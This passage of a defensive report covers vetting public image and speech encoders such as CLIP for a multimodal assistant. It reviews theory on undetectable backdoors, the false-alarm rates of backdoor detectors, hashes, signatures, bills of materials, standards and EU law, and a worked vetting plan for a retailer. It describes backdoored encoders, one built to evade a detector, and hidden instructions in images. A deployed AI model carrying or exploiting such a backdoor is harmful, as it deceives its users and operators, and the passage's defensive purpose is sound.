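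CLIP and Whisper are not models of this kind, because training adjusts all their layers. The proof therefore doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor in their weights from every possible test. It also assumes that the attacker supplies the model in the first place, so there is no clean original to compare it with.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends earlier theory on undetectable backdoors to deep networks in general, including cases where testers can see the weights. The result requires the network to have gone through cryptographic obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for a network of CLIP's size, and an obfuscated public encoder would itself look suspicious.

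*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. If the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, the defender can succeed for any family of models simple enough to learn efficiently. The paper also uses obfuscation to prove that no efficient defence always works for sufficiently complex models.

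A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this by combining a model's answers to several randomised inputs instead of relying on its answer to one. The proofs cover functions with a simple known structure, such as nearly linear ones, but not image encoders.

### How much an alarm means

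If backdoored encoders are rare, most of the encoders that even a good detector flags will be clean. Suppose, for illustration, that one public encoder in 1,000 has a backdoor (nobody knows the real share), and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored encoders and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Only about 2% of the encoders it flags would then have a backdoor.

If 100 of 100,000 encoders had a backdoor, the detector would flag 95 of them, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 2% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct.

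The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of backdoored encoders caught ÷ share of clean encoders flagged)

In this example, the odds that the encoder is backdoored are 1 to 999 before any alarm, and an alarm multiplies them by 19. A second alarm from an unrelated detector with the same error rates would multiply them by 19 again, raising the probability to about 27%. A third would raise it to about 87%. These figures hold only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. An encoder with a natural weakness, like the one AMDET found in the official CLIP, might set off several of them.

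An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and how much work that takes depends on who is scanning. A developer with two candidate encoders can choose the one that passed. A model-sharing site that scans 100,000 encoders would have to examine thousands of encoders that have no backdoor, or warn their makers without good grounds.

The published error rates are often worse than those in this example. At AMDET's error rates for CLIP's text encoder, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct. AMDET raised no false alarms for SigLIP, but each test included only 300 clean encoders, so the true false-alarm rate could still be 1%. At that rate, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

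In the example, only five of the 94,910 encoders that pass the test have a backdoor, or about one in 19,000. But this assumes that the detector catches 95% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If an attacker has trained an encoder to evade the detector, as BadVision does with DECREE, a pass gives no evidence that the encoder is clean.

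## Provenance checks and a vetting procedure

A developer can establish almost beyond doubt whether a downloaded encoder is the file its maker published, whereas backdoor detectors produce uncertain results. This check is the easiest part of verifying provenance, the record of who made a model artifact, what it was made from, and whether it has changed since. It takes little time and rules out altered copies, but it cannot reveal a weakness or backdoor in the maker's own release, so the developer also needs to test the encoder and limit what the finished system can do.

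### What each provenance check proves

#### Hashes and pinned versions

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces an unrelated hash. The chance that two given files share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash.

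A hash match proves that two files are identical, so the check is only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. An attacker who uploads an altered encoder can publish the matching hash on the same page. The developer should take the hash from somewhere the attacker would have to break into separately, such as the maker's own website. The check should also cover every file, because a changed configuration file can alter how the software resizes or recolours pictures before they reach the encoder, even when the weights match.

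Model hubs normally deliver the latest version of a model when a developer requests it by name. Pinning means requesting one exact version instead. This protects the developer if an attacker later takes over the model maker's account and replaces the files, but it doesn't show that the pinned version was sound. A product that uses a pinned version also keeps any flaw that the maker has since fixed.

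A converted copy cannot match the original's hash, so the developer has to repeat the conversion or compare the numbers. If W is a weight in the original and W′ is the same weight in a 16-bit copy, an honest conversion gives

W′ = round₁₆(W)

for every weight. In the most common 16-bit format, this rounding changes a weight of ordinary size by at most about 0.05%, so a larger difference needs an explanation. Stronger compression changes the weights more, which makes repeating the conversion the better check.

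#### Signatures

A digital signature ties a hash to an identity. The publisher calculates

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the files)

and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool that does this for models of any format or size. The Open Source Security Foundation runs the project, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. According to OpenSSF, publishers can sign with an ordinary pair of keys, a certificate they issue themselves, or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to online accounts.

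Anyone checking an encoder's signature has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign an altered encoder with their own account, and that signature will be valid for that account. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user enters the identity that the signer claims, and the tool compares it with the signature.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose of signing as detecting changes made after training. A signature therefore shows that a file is the publisher's, but it will still be valid if the publisher trained on poisoned images or an attacker altered the weights before the publisher signed them. Google (2025) hopes to extend signing to datasets. That would prove which data the publisher used, but someone would still have to search the data for planted examples.

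Model-signing tools are new. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, was still labelled "alpha". OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* stated that published models came with no strong assurances of provenance. Neither source reports how many models are signed.

#### File formats and shipped code

Safetensors is a file format that stores only weights and, unlike pickle, cannot contain commands. Each file starts with a list of every array's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers. Converting a file to a safer format can introduce another risk. OWASP cites an attack published by HiddenLayer in which an attacker uses a conversion service to tamper with other people's models. A developer who has only a pickle file can convert it on an isolated machine instead.

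Developers can also refuse to run code that comes with a model and load the weights with a standard library. This would disable the backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built. They stored their steering vector alongside the weights, but standard code doesn't add it to the calculation. An array in the weights file that the standard code doesn't use is therefore a reason to investigate.

Refusing separate code files doesn't help if the model's format contains the computation graph (the calculation the model performs) as well as the weights. Briglia and colleagues include computation graphs among the places where an attacker could hide a backdoor. An attacker could also compromise the standard library, so developers should pin its version and check its hash too.

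#### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the parts of a program and where they came from. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of what one should contain for an AI system. The list includes each model's producer, version, hash and parent models, and each dataset's source, collection method and hash.

In a bill of materials for LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, a developer could name OpenAI as the producer and record the hash of the weights. The entry for training data would be nearly empty because OpenAI has not released the dataset, and the bill of materials can only show that this information is missing.

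The document is most useful after someone announces a flaw in an encoder. A company with 40 products can search for the encoder's hash and find the affected products within minutes. Fine-tuned copies have different hashes, but the company can find them too if the document records which model they came from.

These entries are only claims by whoever wrote them. In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that the two main formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. Signing the document shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group adds that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and recommends linking it to security advisories and vulnerability scanners.

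### Which check covers which risk

No single check covers all the ways an encoder can cause harm. In the table, "altered weights" and "harmful code" refer to changes someone makes after the maker releases the encoder.

| Check | Weakness in an untampered encoder | Altered weights | Poisoned training data | Harmful code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's hash or signature | no | yes | no | yes, if it covers every file |
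| Pinned version | no | later swaps only | no | later swaps only |
| Weight-only format | no | no | no | only commands in the weights file |
| Refusing shipped code | no | no | no | yes, except in other software |
| Bill of materials | helps trace affected products | helps trace affected products | helps trace affected products | helps trace affected products |
| Accuracy tests | finds ordinary errors | rarely | rarely | rarely |
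| Perturbation tests | measures it | no | no | no |
| Backdoor detectors | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Hardened encoder | partly | no | no | no |
| Loading on an isolated machine | no | no | no | limits the damage |
| Limits on the system's actions | limits the damage | limits the damage | limits the damage | only damage from wrong answers |

The provenance checks do not protect against natural weaknesses or poisoned training data. Limits on the system's actions are less precise, but they help against wrong answers from any cause, including causes not yet discovered.

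### Advice and standards

Most guidance on third-party models is voluntary. The US standards agency NIST notes in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) that conventional vulnerability scanning can manage some supply-chain risks, but that finding poisoned models requires new methods. It calls designing models that resist this kind of poisoning a critical open problem. Its most practical advice is to treat any model as untrusted and build the application so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do little harm.

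OWASP's 2025 entry advises developers to use models from verifiable sources, check hashes and signatures, and keep a signed inventory. It also recommends having testers attack the model in its intended use, because someone can fine-tune a harmful model to pass public benchmarks. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its risk list in August, in which supply-chain risk fell from third place to fourth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The ranking weighted a practitioner vote at three-quarters and public incident records at one-quarter, and 6,639 of those records had enough detail to classify. The incidents cover language-model applications in general, so the ranking is weak evidence about encoders in particular.

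ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, is more specific. It requires developers to assess the risks of external components and repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use. A company that chooses a poorly documented model must explain why in writing, add safeguards, and share the explanation with users. This would probably apply to a company that uses OpenAI's CLIP, because CLIP's model page discloses so little.

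ETSI also requires developers to record where they obtained public training data. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that an attacker bought a domain, the encoder's maker can check whether the training data includes images collected from it while the attacker owned it.

These "shall" requirements are compulsory only for organisations that claim to follow the standard or that must follow it under a contract or law. ETSI notes that some provisions are less applicable to systems that involve open-source models.

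The G7 list is also voluntary. It supplements the general requirements for software inventories, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Australian government's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), advises companies to put security requirements in supplier contracts and make sure suppliers report vulnerabilities. A company that downloads a free encoder usually has no such contract, so it may have nobody obliged to warn it about vulnerabilities.

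### Binding duties in the European Union

*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note from the American law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts the voluntary G7 guidance with parallel duties in the EU AI Act that will be binding once they take effect. The most relevant is Article 15, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause errors. An ordinary customer-service assistant would usually not count as high-risk.

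*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

Article 25 of the Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give the system's provider, but it exempts most components that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence. An encoder like CLIP would probably be exempt. A company building a high-risk system on it would then have to protect the system without any right under this article to information from the encoder's maker.

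The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including many that are not high-risk under the AI Act. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including free ones. They must also keep a bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct dependencies, and report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainer. The text of the Cyber Resilience Act does not require the bill of materials to describe an encoder's training data.

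Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. The Act would normally apply to an assistant sold as part of an app or device, but may not apply to one that customers use only through a website.

### A worked example

Suppose a small household appliance retailer wants an assistant that can identify the damaged part from a photograph of a broken machine, check the warranty, and book a repair or offer a refund. The company has two developers and plans to connect a public image encoder to an open language model.

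The times below are rough estimates for a well-known encoder that runs on standard software. They exclude the time to build the assistant.

| Step | Effort | Finding that would stop release |
|---|---|---|
| Source | half a day | nobody can trace the copy to the encoder's maker |
| Files | half a day to a day | an unexplained mismatch in a hash, signature or converted weight |
| Code | half a day to a day | the encoder works only with code that no specialist has reviewed |
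| Behavioural tests | 3–5 days | frequent serious errors on customers' photographs, or an unexplained sign of tampering |
| Integration | 2 days | the finished product produces different embeddings from the tested encoder |
| Limits on actions | 2–3 days | a photograph alone can trigger a large payment or safety advice |
| Monitoring | 1–2 days, then about an hour a week | staff cannot tell which encoder and photograph led to an action |
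| Replacement | 1–2 days | the company cannot switch off photographs without closing the whole assistant |

The total is 10.5 to 16.5 working days. If the encoder needs its own code, a specialist review could add a week or more.

#### Source, files and code

Developers should start from the maker's website or paper and follow its link to the model, because a search on a model hub may lead to a copy. They should write down the maker, version, licence and whatever is known about the training data. This record becomes the encoder's entry in the bill of materials.

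The developers then download one pinned version in a weight-only format, check the hash of every file, and keep their own copy on a company server. All later work should use this copy, so a change on the hub cannot reach the product. If the maker offers no hash or signature outside the hub, the developers can compare the file with copies that other organisations obtained earlier. If the copies match, a recent swap is unlikely, but all of them could contain an older alteration.

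Developers should first load the encoder on a machine without internet access, passwords or customer data. They should use a standard library, refuse any code that comes with the model, and check the weights file for missing or unused arrays. If the encoder needs custom code, they should choose another one or pay for a specialist review. Reading the code quickly themselves would give little protection, since most practitioners in Briglia and colleagues' study missed the backdoor even after a warning.

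#### Behavioural tests

The developers should first repeat one of the maker's published tests. A score much lower than the published one may indicate the wrong file or a preprocessing mistake. They should then collect several hundred photographs like those customers will send, including dark, blurred and badly framed ones. Some should show an object labelled with the wrong brand or part name, because an encoder may give more weight to written words than to the object's appearance. For a speech encoder, the equivalent test would use recordings with customers' accents, telephone-quality sound and household noise.

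A perfect score on a few hundred photographs still leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

so 300 photographs without a serious error are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. The calculation applies only to photographs like those in the test, so it gives no information about a hidden trigger.

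The team should also test the encoder against some published universal perturbations. An ordinary public encoder will probably fail, and replacing it with another ordinary one may not help. Failure need not stop the release, but it means the assistant must not rely on a photograph for anything important. A hardened encoder may be worth the loss of accuracy if many customers have a reason to cheat.

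Backdoor detectors matter most when the company cannot trace the encoder to its maker or has to use someone else's fine-tuned copy. If every file matches the official release, the weights are unlikely to have been altered, and an alarm may come from a natural weakness in the encoder. The developers could then spend their time on other tests.

#### Integration

The developers now train the connector and test the whole assistant. They need to repeat the photograph and perturbation tests because the connector and language model affect how much a change in the embedding alters the answer.

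Developers should also save the embeddings of about 100 test photographs and recalculate them on the production system. The two sets should be nearly identical, so an average cosine similarity below, say, 0.99 should be investigated. The cause might be a different file, a preprocessing error, or compression used to save memory. If developers fine-tune the encoder, they should save new embeddings and a new hash afterwards.

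ETSI also requires developers to manage the risk from functions that a system doesn't need, and gives the example of a multimodal model used for only one kind of input. If the retailer's assistant needs only photographs and text, the developers should disable audio, which removes the need to vet a second encoder.

#### Limits on what a photograph or recording can do

These limits protect the company most because they work even if every earlier check missed something. The developers should enforce them in ordinary software outside the language model, so that a false description of a photograph cannot change them.

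The assistant could use a photograph to suggest a spare part or draft a repair request, since mistakes there are cheap to correct. Before paying a refund, the software should check the order record and the customer's account. It could approve refunds of up to €25 automatically, with a limit of €500 a day for the whole company, and send the rest to an employee. Then

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

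or €1,500 if an attack goes unnoticed for a three-day weekend. The attacker's success rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the company doesn't need to know it.

Some harm has no such limit. If a customer sends a photograph of a gas cooker, the assistant should give standard safety instructions and refer the customer to a technician. It should never conclude from the photograph that the cooker is safe to use.

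For speech, the company should require confirmation through a channel that doesn't use the audio encoder, such as a button in the customer's account. Ziv and colleagues made a speech system recognize recordings of other sentences as "Unlock the door". Spoken confirmation would offer little protection if the attacker could add another sound to the reply.

Invicti quotes similar advice from the 2026 OWASP list, which is to build systems so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. The same limits help against written instructions hidden in a picture, which can work even if the encoder has no flaw.

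#### Monitoring and replacement

For each action, the company should record the encoder's version, the assistant's description of the photograph and the result. It should keep the photographs long enough to investigate complaints, but no longer than privacy rules allow. A group of visibly different photographs with almost the same embedding is a warning sign, because a backdoor like BadVision would produce such a group. Most of these groups will have innocent causes, such as many customers photographing the same model of washing machine, so an employee should look at them before anyone raises an alarm.

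Someone should also follow security announcements from the encoder's maker and the hub. If a serious flaw appears, the quickest response is to stop accepting photographs and ask customers to type the appliance's model number. The developers should practise this before release. Going back to last month's version of the assistant won't help, because that version probably contains the same encoder.

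A permanent replacement takes longer, because a connector trained for one encoder does not work with another's embeddings. Retraining a system like LLaVA-1.5 takes only about a day, but the company would also have to repeat most of the vetting. Keeping a second system ready, with an encoder from a different maker, would reduce the delay but would require doing much of the work twice.

### Who should do the work

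The retailer has to set its own refund limits and test its own assistant, because nobody else knows how it will use the assistant. But the retailer is poorly equipped to examine the encoder. ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system, though a small company may not be able to afford them.

Many systems use the same few encoders, so one shared audit of each could replace much of this work. If 1,000 companies each spend four days testing the same encoder, they spend 4,000 working days in total, or about 18 years of one person's work, and most of them repeat the same basic tests. A team of four could spend a year on that encoder for less than a quarter of the effort and examine it far more thoroughly.

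The team could search the training data for planted examples, measure the encoder's response to known perturbations, and run detectors designed for different kinds of backdoor. It could also publish the official release's scores to help others judge a suspicious copy. The results would apply only to the exact files tested, identified by their hashes, so a developer who fine-tuned the encoder would have to repeat some of the tests.

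Public audits are difficult to fund because a company benefits from them whether or not it pays. The most likely sponsors are model hubs, governments and large companies that use the encoder. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for free and open-source software, partly to help manufacturers meet their due diligence obligations. These programmes could serve as a framework for shared audits, although it is unclear whether a file of weights would qualify as software.

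Auditors would also need the training data, which many makers keep private for legal or commercial reasons. A maker could let auditors examine the data on its own computers without giving them a copy. Without access, auditors could still test the encoder's behaviour, but they would be much less likely to find a backdoor planted through the data.

Finally, auditors need a way to warn users. A hub can put a notice on the model's page, but this won't reach a company that downloaded the file two years ago or received it inside another product. Bills of materials would help these companies find the encoder once they hear about the problem. Auditors would also have to decide when to publish, since details of a weakness help attackers as well as users. They could tell the maker and the largest users first, then publish when a replacement is ready or attacks begin.

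If a shared audit misses a backdoor, thousands of developers may stop looking for it. Having two teams audit the encoder with different methods would reduce this risk, as would a report that lists what the auditors did not test.

### Training one's own encoder

A company that trains its own encoder controls the weights and the code, and knows where its data came from. Attackers have no public copy to calculate perturbations on. The company can also choose data that suits its purpose, such as medical scans or factory noise, instead of adapting an encoder trained mainly on web data.

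A medium-sized company could afford the computing cost of training an encoder. According to the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI trained its largest image encoder of the type used in LLaVA for 12 days on 256 graphics processors, or about 74,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, one successful run would cost about $150,000. Newer processors would need fewer hours but cost more per hour to rent.

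Data and staff are likely to cost more. Few companies own as much data as CLIP or Whisper was trained on. Those that collect it from the web face the same risk of poisoning as the makers of public encoders, usually with fewer people to check for it. Keeping the weights secret doesn't remove natural weaknesses, since perturbations computed on public CLIP encoders have worked against closed systems such as GPT-4o.

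For the retailer, training an encoder would cost far more than vetting a public one and would probably give worse results. The case for training one is stronger for a company with a large, well-documented collection of its own data, or one whose product could injure people if an attacker controlled how it processed images or audio. That company would still need behavioural tests and limits on the system's actions.
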